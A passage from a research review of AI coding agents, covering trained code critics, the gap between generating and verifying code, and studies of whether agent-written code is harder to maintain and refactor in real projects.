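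The labels may also have contributed. A program counted as correct in training if it passed at least 80% of its tests, to allow for correct programs that ran too slowly. A version of `last_items` that failed only for `n = 0` could easily have met that threshold. Training on such labels does less to teach a judge to look for rare failures, which often distinguish a nearly correct program from a correct one.

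*ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains a separate critic alongside the model that writes the code. The two start from the same base model, but each has its own small set of trained weights, so improving one does not directly change the other. The writer produces eight programs for a problem, and a test run shows which ones work. From these results, the critic learns to predict whether each program passes, to score passing programs above failing ones, and to name the type of failure, such as a timeout or a wrong import.

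The critic's scores also affect the writer's training, but only as far as they agree with the tests. If A is the program's result relative to its group, as in GRPO, and S is the critic's score on the same kind of scale, the writer learns from

A + 0.5 × ρ × S,

where ρ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results for those eight programs. Suppose two of the eight pass, so a failing program has A = −0.58. If the critic rates one of the failures well above average, with S = 1, and ρ is 0.6, the total is −0.58 + 0.3 = −0.28. Training then discourages that program less than the other failures, which is useful if it was nearly right. If the critic's scores have no relation to the test results, ρ is zero and the critic has no effect.

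This design has a weakness on the hardest problems. When all eight programs fail, the critic's scores have no effect in the formula because there are no differences in test results for them to match. Pass-or-fail results also give the writer the least information in these cases.

The trained critic was clearly better than a model only asked to act as a reviewer. It scored 0.73 compared with 0.60 on AUROC, the measure used earlier for patch ratings, where 0.5 is guessing. It also named the type of failure more accurately, with an F1 of 64.6% compared with 38.2%. At an AUROC of 0.73, however, it would still score a failing program above a passing one in about 27 of 100 pairs.

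The writer also improved. With up to eight test runs per problem, the 8B system solved an average of 48.3% of problems across six benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for a writer trained without a critic. The system solved 45.2% when the critic's scores weren't used to train the writer, so most of the gain came from using them in training rather than from having a critic available afterwards.

### What the reward covers

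The simplest explanation for the weak transfer is that the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, not on whether the model could tell afterwards. Training reinforces checking only if the model does it while working and it changes the result. Agents that use tools have to read the result of each step before choosing the next, which may be why the tool-use specialist in *To Mix or To Merge* became such a good judge.

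Even training a model as a critic can fail to make it a better judge. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to comment on another model's answers to school maths problems, at first rewarding it according to whether the other model's revised answer was right. The comments became more useful, but the critic did not become reliably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Some versions of the reward made it too cautious, so it left mistakes alone, while another made it push for changes too often, which spoiled correct answers.

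The second problem follows from the size of the rewards. In that version, the critic earned 1 when a wrong answer became right, 0.2 when a right answer stayed right, and nothing when the final answer was wrong. Suppose a suggested change is as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one, and let p be the chance that the answer is already right. Suggesting a change is worthwhile for the critic if

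1 × (1 − p) > 0.2 × p,

which is true whenever p is below 83%. So the critic would do best to recommend changing an answer that it considered 80% likely to be correct.

Xi and colleagues got better results by splitting the training into two stages. They first rewarded the critic only for correct verdicts, then added a reward for useful comments while keeping the one for verdicts. Someone training a code reviewer would face the same choice, because a reward for bugs fixed is a poor measure of how often the reviewer interferes with working code.

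### Mistakes that the writer and the judge share

A model may also miss a mistake because it reviews the code with the same misunderstanding that caused the mistake. If a model has wrongly learned that `items[-n:]` returns an empty list when `n` is 0, it will write code that relies on this and then approve it. This differs from the self-correction blind spot, where a model can correct the mistake but doesn't. More training in judging code will not help much unless it also corrects the misunderstanding.

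Lu and colleagues found that checking helped less as the writer's and judge's answers became more alike, which suggests that the two share mistakes. A more capable judge helps, but a more capable writer makes mistakes that are harder to spot. When Song and colleagues paired models of different sizes, the gain from checking grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the writer. Keeping only the answers that passed all of several checks usually helped a little, because the checks made partly different mistakes.

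Training can also draw on more than one model. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had three small models from different companies answer maths problems in turn, each seeing the answers before it. The last answer served as the reference for training instead of an answer key. The models' accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points, depending on the benchmark, while the average generation-verification gap fell by 26% to 40%. Feng and colleagues count the smaller gap as progress. As in the earlier example, a gap can shrink because the writing has improved, without the judging getting worse.

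### Is checking easier than solving?

As the sudoku example showed, some solutions take far less work to check than to find, which suggests that judging should be easier than writing. Feng and colleagues cite research suggesting that the same is true of the networks behind language models, where checking requires a simpler network than long planning does.

This argument is about how much work a task requires, not what a particular model has learned. The smaller models in Song and colleagues' study could not use the easy check for sudoku even when given instructions. The argument also implies that models should judge better than they write, so it cannot explain why they sometimes judge worse.

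For many tasks, including the search for a rare bug, checking an answer isn't much easier than producing it. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change, which nobody could assess without answering hard economic questions.

A choice of refactoring is also hard to check automatically, because the tests should pass before and after. *The Future of Facts* separates judgements of taste from facts and computation because taste is hard to measure objectively. Research proposals pose a similar problem. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton found that the best model matched experts' choices between proposals 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

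Cao and He acknowledge that their method would need a different source of feedback for refactoring. The blind ratings and timed follow-up changes suggested earlier for comparing refactorings could also serve as training rewards, though both would be slow to collect.

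## Is agent-written code harder to build on?

A complexity score measures code quality indirectly. A more direct test is to ask for a further change and see whether it succeeds. SlopCodeBench does this, but its later tasks may also be harder. To isolate the effect of the code, researchers have to set the same task twice, starting once from an agent's code and once from a person's.

### Two versions of the same functions

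In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this with a method they call CodeThread. They took existing benchmarks in which an agent has to resolve an issue in a real project, and split each task into two steps:

1. The researchers delete the bodies of some functions but keep their names and inputs. An agent fills in the missing code, using a description of what each function should do.
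2. An agent tries to resolve the original issue, starting either from the agent's version or from the developers' original.

The second step uses the same model, issue and tests for both versions, so a consistent difference in success should come from the code written in the first step.

An agent's version counted only if it passed every test that the developers' version passed and failed the tests for the issue, so that there was still an issue to resolve. The researchers prepared 1,377 tasks from 78 projects in ten languages, but only a little over half passed these checks for GLM-4.7 and for MiniMax M2.5. The main comparison uses the 406 tasks that remained for all four models. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of issues a model resolved when it built on agent code instead of the developers' code.

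| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agent code led to worse results in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The largest drop was on SWE-bench Pro, where GLM's success rate fell from 45.2% to 32.0%. Tasks in that benchmark often involve several files. The exceptions were small. Claude solved one more task on FeatBench, and GPT-5 solved one more task in one comparison and two more in another. GPT-5's 12.5-point loss was also a difference of only two tasks.

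Across all models' combined results, including tasks not shared by all models, the success rate was about 53% on the developers' code and 48% on agent code. Each model had only one run per version, so some of the individual differences are chance. But in the 454 cases where a model succeeded on only one version, that version was the developers' 64% of the time, which is unlikely to be chance.

The average drop was 4.1 points for bug fixes, 6.3 for new features and 8.2 for refactoring. The drop may be larger for refactoring because it depends on more of the existing code. However, there were only 70 refactoring tasks, and the results varied widely between models. GLM lost 15.7 points and MiniMax lost 12.9, while GPT-5 gained 2.9.

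### What separated the two versions

Patel, Hou and colleagues then looked for features that could explain why one version worked and the other didn't. They had complete data for 405 of the 454 cases and fitted a logistic regression:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₂x₁₂ + adjustments for model and benchmark.

P is the probability that the developers' version was the one that led to success, and each x is a feature of the code or the task. Raising a feature by one unit multiplies the odds, P / (1 − P), by the odds ratio, e^β. A ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference.

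| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's functions have higher cyclomatic complexity than the developers' | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Agent's functions are longer than the developers' | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Agent's functions check inputs or handle errors differently | 1.83 | 1.15–2.92 |
| Second step adds more code when it starts from agent code | 1.88 | 1.02–3.46 |
| Other models usually resolve the issue | 1.42 | 1.12–1.78 |

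Two further measures of the size and complexity of the agent's functions had ratios of 1.00 and 1.03. The intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate effect, but we see no sign that longer or more complex functions caused the failures.

Changes to input checks and error handling had a clearer effect. The odds that the developers' version won were 1.83 times as high when the agent had made such a change. If the developers' version won 60% of these cases when the agent had made no such change (odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5), it would win about 73% when the agent had made one (odds of about 2.75).

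A change of this kind can be very small. For example, these two functions both return a timeout from a program's settings:

```python
def get_timeout(settings):
    return settings["timeout"]

def get_timeout(settings):
    return settings.get("timeout", 30)
```

The two functions behave alike when the setting exists. If it is missing, the first raises an error and the second returns 30. If an agent later adds code to catch the error and print a warning about the missing setting, the warning will never appear with the second function. Both functions have a complexity of 1, so the metric can't distinguish them.

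In one case from the study, the developers' version of a C function stopped and reported failure when an operation went wrong. The agent's version printed the error and carried on if the error message contained certain words. In another case, an agent added a `disabled` property to an option in a web interface, so clicking the option no longer opened a dialog box. The second step copied the property to a new option, and all nine tests for the issue failed.

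Examples like these account for a minority of the failures. The researchers used a language model to examine 262 cases where only the developers' version led to success and the agent's functions differed in more than style. The difference was still there after the second step in 86% of cases, but the model traced the failed test to it in only 54 (20.6%) and classified 195 of the failures as unrelated. The regression also explains only a small part of the variation in outcomes.

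Some of the changed error handling may also come from the descriptions, which a language model wrote after reading the original functions, rather than from the agents themselves. In a published example from the astronomy library Astropy, the description requires an error when two inputs have incompatible dimensions, but none of its four implementation steps includes that check. An agent that followed the description closely could add behaviour that the developers' code did not have.

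### Inheriting unfinished work

CodeThread excludes agent code that fails existing tests, but in practice an agent's mistake can go unnoticed in a project. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept such mistakes in. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Most of the changes are small, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' versions.

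The researchers tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each system attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from its own earlier code. Every attempt began in a new session, and the agents never saw the tests.

An attempt fully succeeded if the code passed the tests for the new task and all earlier tasks in the sequence. The last column shows the difference in percentage points when only the new task's tests count.

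| Agent-built starting code | Paired attempts | Full success from developers' code | Full success from agent's code | Difference on new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 |

All ten combinations of system and model solved fewer new tasks when they started from their own code. The average gap grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. Ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain the gap. On the first change, when both runs started from identical code, the runs that later used the agent's own code did 1.8 points better.

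Of the agent-built starting points, 68% already failed an earlier test. For the second change, this means the agent had failed the first task, which even the best combination solved only 53% of the time. In 28% of the failing cases, the agent had made no valid change in the previous task. In another 26%, the tests used a name that didn't exist in the agent's code or called a function with the wrong inputs. Some of those agents may have written reasonable code but chosen different names than the developers did.

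The 1.9% figure may understate how well agents can repair code, because nobody asked them to fix the old failures or showed them the failed tests. But the old failures also interfered with later tasks. In `python_unidiff`, a library that reads descriptions of code changes, Claude Code with DeepSeek had to add a function that accepts text. Its function split the text into lines but dropped the line endings, which the library needs. The next task was to make another part of the library accept text. The agent kept the line endings and passed when it started from the developers' code, but it copied its earlier mistake and failed when it started from its own.

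Pan and colleagues found no clear disadvantage when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests. They also excluded cases where the earlier work had already solved the next task or where they couldn't check whether it had, which left 619 cases. In these, agents fully succeeded 57.0% of the time when starting from their own code and 54.3% when starting from the developers', a difference of 2.7 points (interval −0.5 to +6.1). On the new task alone, agents did 1.1 points worse when starting from their own code (interval −3.8 to +1.6), so a small disadvantage is still possible.

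### Why the two studies disagree

In CodeThread, models did about five points worse when building on agent code, even though all of that code had passed the existing tests. But in SWE-Maintain, agent code that had passed the earlier tests seemed as good a starting point as the developers' code.

The most likely explanation is that CodeThread's agents had to recreate more behaviour. In CodeThread, an agent rewrites whole functions from a description, and the existing tests check only part of what the originals did. In SWE-Maintain, an agent usually makes a small change to working code, so most of the surrounding behaviour stays the same. Dristi and Dwyer found that about a fifth of the rewrites that changed a program's behaviour still passed all its existing tests. If CodeThread's agents made similar changes, some would cause problems only when the next task depended on the behaviour that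 had changed.

The studies also differ in how closely the two tasks are related. CodeThread's second task always depends on the code from the first, while 55 of the 200 later tasks in SWE-Maintain have no functional connection to the earlier ones. Including these unrelated tasks could make SWE-Maintain's average understate any harm from building on agent-written code. But when an agent's earlier change had touched functions that the next task needed to modify, agents were more likely to succeed only when starting from their own code, so working on the same functions twice was not a disadvantage in itself.

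SWE-Maintain used newer models too, and its 647 passing cases come disproportionately from easier sequences. Nobody has yet run the same models through both tests, so it isn't clear how much each difference matters.

One case in SWE-Maintain shows how code can pass its tests and still cause trouble later. An agent had to make `parse_crontab`, a library for scheduled tasks, work with Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The developers' solution defined a replacement called `xrange` for the whole file, while the agent changed only the uses of `xrange` that the task involved. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next one. The third task started from code that included later additions from the project's history, some of which used `xrange`. With the agent's version, 8 of the 10 tests failed because `xrange` did not exist.

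This is partly a product of the experiment. The developers who wrote the later code knew that their file defined `xrange`, and they would probably have noticed if they had been working from the agent's version, which didn't define it. But the developers' solution did work for future code as well as existing code, and the tests at the time didn't measure that.

### The same project, clean and messy

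Agent code and human code differ in many ways besides tidiness. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) tried to vary only tidiness by making a cleaner and a messier version of each of six Java and Python projects. For three projects, agents started with clean code and made it worse by merging functions, copying logic and adding unused code. For the other three, agents started with messier code and fixed problems reported by SonarQube, a static analyser. Both versions of each project had to pass the same, or nearly the same, tests. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, so they have an interest in showing that its warnings matter.

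They wrote 33 tasks that describe what the program should do without naming any files or functions. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each task ten times on each version, for a total of 660 attempts. The table shows how results on the cleaner version differed from those on the messier one.

| Measure | All 33 tasks | 14 tasks across several modules | 13 tasks in one complex area |
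|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests passed | −0.9 points | −2.6 points | +0.1 points |
| Input tokens | −7.1% | −10.7% | +1.8% |
| Files read | +3.2% | −0.6% | +11.2% |
| Repeat visits to edited files | −33.8% | −50.8% | −20.2% |

Cleaner code did not help the agent complete more of the work. The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner versions and 92.1% on the messier ones. These scores left little room for improvement, so harder tasks might have shown a difference.

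The agent used 7.1% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens on cleaner code, and it returned to files it had already edited about a third less often. Trivedi and Schmitt interpret the repeat visits as a sign that the agent was unsure about its earlier edits. That is plausible, though an agent might also reopen a file because it has another edit to make there.

The token saving is less certain than one would expect from the number of attempts. Across ten attempts at the same task, the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. Six of the 33 tasks were controls, set in parts of the projects that were identical in both versions, and input tokens still differed by 3.8% between versions on those. Of the other 27 tasks, 16 used fewer input tokens on the cleaner version and 11 used more.

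The effect of a clean-up on token use depended on what it changed. BCEL, a Java library, had two methods of several hundred lines that each handled a long list of instructions. The clean-up replaced each one with a short method and about ten named helpers. The agent could then search for the right helper, and it used 35% fewer input tokens on a task involving this code. In Genie, a tool for managing computing jobs, the clean-up added helpers around the main logic but left that logic unchanged. The agent then had more code to look through, and it used 8% more input tokens on a task involving that code.

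The six pairs also differed in how much tidier the cleaner version was. In Genie, the clean-up lowered a complexity score only from 23.5 to 22.2 per thousand lines. The pair with the largest contrast, a private SonarSource project, scored 216.5 in the messier version and 34.0 in the cleaner one. The agent used 29% fewer input tokens when working on that cleaner version.

These savings don't count the tokens used for the clean-up itself. If tidying a project took as many tokens as one ordinary task, and each later task then used 7.1% fewer, it would take about 14 tasks to recover them. Cleaning a large project could easily take more tokens than that, while splitting one enormous function that agents often edit might take far fewer.

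### Can a structural score predict failure?

SWE-Maintain offers one test of whether poor structure makes the next task fail. Pan and colleagues compared six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including size, complexity and how much other code depended on them. None was clearly associated with cases where an agent succeeded when starting from the developers' code but failed when starting from its own. There were only 36 such cases, so the test could have missed a real effect. The opposite cases, where an agent succeeded only when starting from its own code, were more common when its earlier changes were simpler.

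A structural score can help predict whether weaker models will break code when they refactor it. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) had models refactor 5,000 Python solutions to contest problems. They scored each solution with CodeHealth, which lowers a file's score for features such as deep nesting and complex functions. CodeHealth comes from CodeScene, a company where two of the researchers work. All five medium-sized models broke healthier programs less often, by 9 to 15 percentage points. With Qwen3-Coder 30B, for example, 80.7% of the healthier programs still passed their tests after refactoring, compared with 72.2% of the rest.

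Even for these models, CodeHealth was a poor predictor of which programs would break. A simple classifier using CodeHealth and two other measures had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the break rates of healthier and less healthy programs differed by 2.7 points, which could be chance. Claude Code broke only about 5% of programs in either group, but it mostly made cautious changes, such as renaming variables, that didn't change the CodeHealth score.

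These results concern code that was already tidy or untidy when the model received it. When Chapados and colleagues' complexity reports led agents to keep their own code flat, the agents passed about as many hidden tests as before. Chapados and colleagues also tried complexity and coverage reports together on two other benchmarks, one where agents rebuilt Python libraries from specifications and one where they updated existing projects to their next release. Test scores rose by an estimated 3.1 and 2.7 points, respectively, but both margins of error just include zero.

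Simpler code can save a later agent some reading and rechecking, especially when a task crosses several modules, and it may help weaker models avoid mistakes. It has not made capable agents measurably more likely to succeed on tasks of the length tested so far. Simplifying code also can't correct a wrong default or restore a missing error, and careless simplification can introduce either problem. Developers who want agents to build safely on earlier agent work have more to gain from rerunning all the old tests after every change than from lowering a complexity score.

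### When a person makes the next change

CodeThread, SWE-Maintain and the cleanliness study all had agents make the later change, so none of them measures how hard the code is for people to maintain. That is a large gap, because people still do most of the maintenance. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed the code added by 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects and found that people made most of the later modifications to agent code under every counting method it used.

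Human maintainers also care about more than tests. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, found that project maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing patches that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written for SWE-bench Verified. Unlike human contributors, the agents could not revise their patches in response to the maintainers' comments, so some of the rejected patches might have become acceptable.

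The closest human equivalent of CodeThread is *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), a late-2024 experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others then extended the resulting code without AI. The researchers found no significant difference in completion time or code quality between participants who extended AI-assisted code and those who extended code written without AI. But the assistants mostly completed lines of code or answered questions in a chat, and the developers remained closely involved. A project in which an agent writes nearly everything could be harder for the next person to understand.

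A smaller study suggests that even the person who supervised the agent may struggle with its code. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code, while the rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent produced more accurate programs but correctly answered far fewer questions about their own code.

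All the students then extended their programs without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better than the chatbot group, but only because they started with more accurate programs. After the researchers adjusted for that, the agent group did worse. Students in the agent group understood their code better when the agent had written simpler code, though the researchers did not vary simplicity on purpose. Simplification may therefore matter more to people who maintain a program than the tests with agents suggest.

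## What agents refactor in real projects

In experiments, researchers choose the code an agent works on and its task, but public GitHub repositories record the changes agents make when developers use them for their own purposes. Several research teams have searched these records for refactorings, and some have tracked agents' code after projects accepted it.

### Which refactorings agents make

In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) started with AIDev, a public collection of about 933,000 pull requests by coding agents. They removed toy projects and kept 14,998 commits to Java files in 1,613 projects. They ran RefactoringMiner, a program that compares the grammatical structure of the code before and after a commit and detects 103 kinds of refactoring. For example, if a method has a new name but the same body, the program records a renamed method.

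The search found 51,412 refactorings. The most common were renaming a variable (7.6%) and changing a variable's type (6.8%). The researchers sorted all the refactorings into three levels and compared them with earlier data on human refactoring.

| Level | What changes | Example | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Only what other code can see, such as names and inputs | Renaming a method | 52.4% | 54.9% |
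| Medium | Both the visible part and the code inside | Moving part of a method into a new one | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Low | Only the code inside a method | Renaming a variable | 27.6% | 24.4% |

The two mixes are similar. The paper's first version reported a much larger gap, with 35.8% of agents' refactorings at the low level, but the revised version draws on more than three times as many refactorings.

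These levels are a poor measure of how much an agent redesigned a program. Renaming `last_items` would count as a high-level refactoring, while splitting a 200-line method into well-chosen parts would count as only medium-level.

We may learn more about design from the reasons for refactoring. GPT-4.1-mini classified the purpose of each commit from its message, the pull request's title and the kinds of refactoring in it. The main purpose was to reduce duplication in 1.1% of agents' commits and to make code reusable in 4.6%, compared with 13.7% and 12.9% in an earlier study of developers at Microsoft. This gap fits the copying that Orlanski and colleagues saw in SlopCodeBench, but part of it may come from the labels. Over half of the agents' commits were labelled "maintainability", compared with 11.7% for the developers. Horikawa and colleagues found that this label was often a catch-all,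 so it could include some commits that removed duplicated code.

Agents often refactor while doing something else. In the paper's revised version, 36.6% of the refactorings were in commits whose messages did not mention refactoring. The first version gave 53.9%, so older summaries may quote the higher number. Even the lower number depends on a broad list of phrases that counted as mentioning refactoring, which includes any word beginning with "fix" or "add". A commit called "Fix login crash" that also renamed three variables would therefore count as mentioning refactoring. GPT-4.1-mini classified 11.4% of the supposed refactoring commits as bug fixes.

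Commits that mix refactoring with new features are harder to review, because the reviewer has to check both that the feature works and that the renamed or rearranged code still does what it did before. Horikawa and colleagues recommend telling agents to put refactoring in separate commits.

### Twenty-two unusual commits

*How do Agents Refactor* (Ottenhof, Penner and colleagues, 2026), a second study of Java projects in AIDev, seems to show something quite different. It found that the five most common refactorings by agents all involved annotations, which are labels such as `@Test` that give other tools information about a piece of code. Together they made up 54% of the agents' 36,196 refactorings. In a comparison group of 86 projects with no updates since January 2021, developers made a wider range of changes, and no single kind made up more than 6% of them.

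Most of this result comes from one agent, Claude Code, which made 16,780 of the refactorings, nearly half the total, in only 22 commits. RefactoringMiner counts each edit separately, so adding the same annotation to 400 methods counts as 400 refactorings. Based on the published percentages, Claude Code made about 92% of the changes in the three largest annotation categories. The study is therefore weak evidence of what agents usually do, but it shows that a refactoring count can be very large even when the code's structure has hardly changed.

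The agents in the study also refactored differently. Copilot's most common changes included removing unneeded inputs and moving classes, while Cursor mostly extracted methods, though it made only 31 refactorings in all.

*Evaluating Autonomous Coding Agents for Code Refactoring and Maintainability*, a master's thesis by Joshi (2026), covers 321,986 pull requests by people and ten agents in four languages. Agents refactored less often than people and in less varied ways, but each refactoring tended to affect a larger region of code.

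### How much the code improved

Horikawa and colleagues measured the code before and after the commits that mentioned refactoring. Medium-level refactorings had the clearest effect, shortening classes by a median of about 15 lines and lowering their total complexity by a median of about 2 points. Low-level refactorings shortened methods by less than half a line and slightly raised their complexity.

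These measurements cover only the class the agent refactored. Like the erosion scores in SlopCodeBench, they can improve when an agent moves complexity elsewhere instead of removing it.

The median change in the number of code smells was zero, but the average number fell because a small share of the commits removed many. Developers' refactorings did no better in Ottenhof and colleagues' comparison group, where the median change was also zero and the average commit added 2.4 smells. Cursor was the only agent whose commits added significantly more smells than the developers' commits, and that result is based on seven commits.

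*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) examined 438 pull requests whose purpose was refactoring. A machine-learning tool assessed whether each commit had improved the code in five respects. It detected better maintainability in 14.9% of commits and better modularity (a cleaner division into parts) in 9.5%. The remaining commits include some that made no difference and some that made the code worse. Two of the researchers read 100 commits without a detected improvement and found many small changes, such as renames, which can help a reader without changing a structural score.

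Project maintainers merged 73.5% of these pull requests. Of the 322 merged, 129 introduced warnings from Pylint, a static analyser, mostly about conventions such as line length, and 27 introduced security warnings. Many also removed existing warnings.

The small changes in these projects may partly reflect what developers asked for. In the contest-code experiment by Hagatulah and colleagues, an agent without specific guidance made mostly low-level changes, and 41% of its Java refactorings were variable renames. Guidance based on code metrics reduced the low-level share from 57% to 32% in Java and from 70% to 49% in Python. The guided agent removed most of the overlong methods, but the number of Java methods with too many inputs rose from 1,080 to 4,825. This may be because splitting a method often means passing its variables between the new parts.

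### What happened after merging

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five agents with 4,027 by people, covering all kinds of work, not just refactoring. It tracked the merged ones for 90 days. The last column shows how often they were followed within that time by a revert, a commit that undoes an earlier one.

| Author | Median lines changed | Median share of comments in added code | Reverts within 90 days |
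|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 0% | 6.1% |
| Devin | 61 | 0% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 4.2% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| People | 52 | 0% | 11.5% |

Most of the structural differences were small. Claude Code's added code had a median nesting depth of four levels, while everyone else's had three, and it had more branches per line. Who wrote a pull request accounted for only about 1% of the variation in nesting or branching, but nearly 10% of the variation in comments.

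For comparisons with people, Kraishan used Cliff's delta. If we pick one pull request by an agent and one by a person at random,

δ = P(the agent's is higher) − P(the agent's is lower).

A value of 0 means that neither tends to be higher. Codex scored −0.19 for the density of overlong lines and "to do" markers, a small effect by convention. The other agents were closer to the human level on this measure. The analysis covers only the lines that a pull request added, so it can't show whether those lines suited the surrounding program.

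Kraishan also measured churn, the amount of later activity relative to the size of the change. If F is the number of later commits to the pull request's most-changed file, and C is the number of lines the pull request changed, then

churn = 100 × F/C.

Claude Code had the lowest median churn, 0.5 later commits per 100 lines compared with 5.3 for people. Most of this gap comes from dividing by pull request size. Three later commits give a churn of 0.6 for a typical Claude Code pull request of 495 lines, but 5.8 for a typical human one of 52 lines. Before dividing by size, the difference was negligible.

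Only Codex and Devin had revert rates that differed significantly from the human rate. The human pull requests all came from projects that agents also worked on. Those projects contain only 9,750 pull requests by all five agents, but the comparison includes 17,756 by Codex alone, so at least 8,000 of Codex's came from projects with no human sample. Reverts may be less common in those projects, whoever writes the code. Kraishan identified reverts from commit messages in the history of each pull request's most-changed file, so the count could include reverts of other changes to that file.

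### Twice as many changes, with no rise in reverts

The revert rate also stayed low at a software company that wanted its engineers to double their output with AI. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there between January 2024 and April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The researchers attribute a smaller increase, about 1.5-fold, to AI use itself.

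Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before, but He and colleagues estimate that a typical developer's reverts still grew 1.4-fold, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. At those rates, a team that used to make 1,000 pull requests, including 20 reverts, would now make 1,800, including 28 reverts. The share would fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, but the team would have eight more failures to deal with.

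Someone also has to notice a problem before reverting it, and people at this company were reviewing less of the code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

Even an accurate count of reverts would be a poor measure of maintainability. Developers usually revert a change because it has broken something, but tangled code can work correctly. Nobody would have a reason to revert the 240-line `main()` function that Claude Opus wrote in SlopCodeBench until it made a later change difficult. By then, other code might depend on it, so rewriting it would be easier than undoing it. Developers also often correct a faulty change with a new commit instead of reverting it. Bug-fix pull requests grew 2.6-fold at the company, faster than pull requests as a whole,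 though He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixed old bugs or new ones. The researchers found no sign of a sudden drop in quality but do not rule out slower damage.

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed every line added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026 until a later commit changed or deleted it, and classified that commit's purpose. Overall, developers and agents replaced agent-written lines at about the same rate as human-written ones, but the rate of corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts) was 46% higher for agent-written lines.

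Two sets of code can have similar overall churn even though one needs more repairs. Xia and Miller found that an increase of 10 percentage points in the share of changes a project merged without review went with about 6% more maintenance of agent code. This is a correlation, and projects that skip reviews may be less careful in other ways. Agents may also work on newer or less stable parts of a program, where anyone's code would need more fixes.

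### Who chose the change, and who wrote the code

Developers decide which tasks to give an agent, and those tasks may be easier or harder than the ones they keep. Codex's low revert rate could therefore mean that it writes better code or that people give it smaller, clearer tasks. CodeThread, by Patel and colleagues, avoids this problem by setting the same task on both versions of the code, but researchers can't do that with records of past work.

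People also filter what agents produce. In Kraishan's data, projects had merged 83% of Codex's pull requests and 76% of those by people, but only 54% of Devin's and 43% of Copilot's. Copilot's revert rate therefore covers only the minority of its pull requests that maintainers accepted. Developers may also have edited an agent's code before committing it, so Horikawa and colleagues describe what they studied as refactoring by people and AI together.

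A commit seldom shows whether the agent noticed a problem itself or a developer told it what to change, so these studies cannot separate an agent's ability to choose a refactoring from its ability to carry one out. Horikawa and colleagues also did not test whether the programs behaved the same after refactoring as before.

RefactoringMiner compares two versions of a file but doesn't record who wrote the first one. The 51,412 refactorings must include some where agents refactored their own earlier code and others where they refactored code written by people, but the published counts combine them. Line histories like Xia and Miller's could help separate the two, because they link each line's original author to the commit that later changed it.
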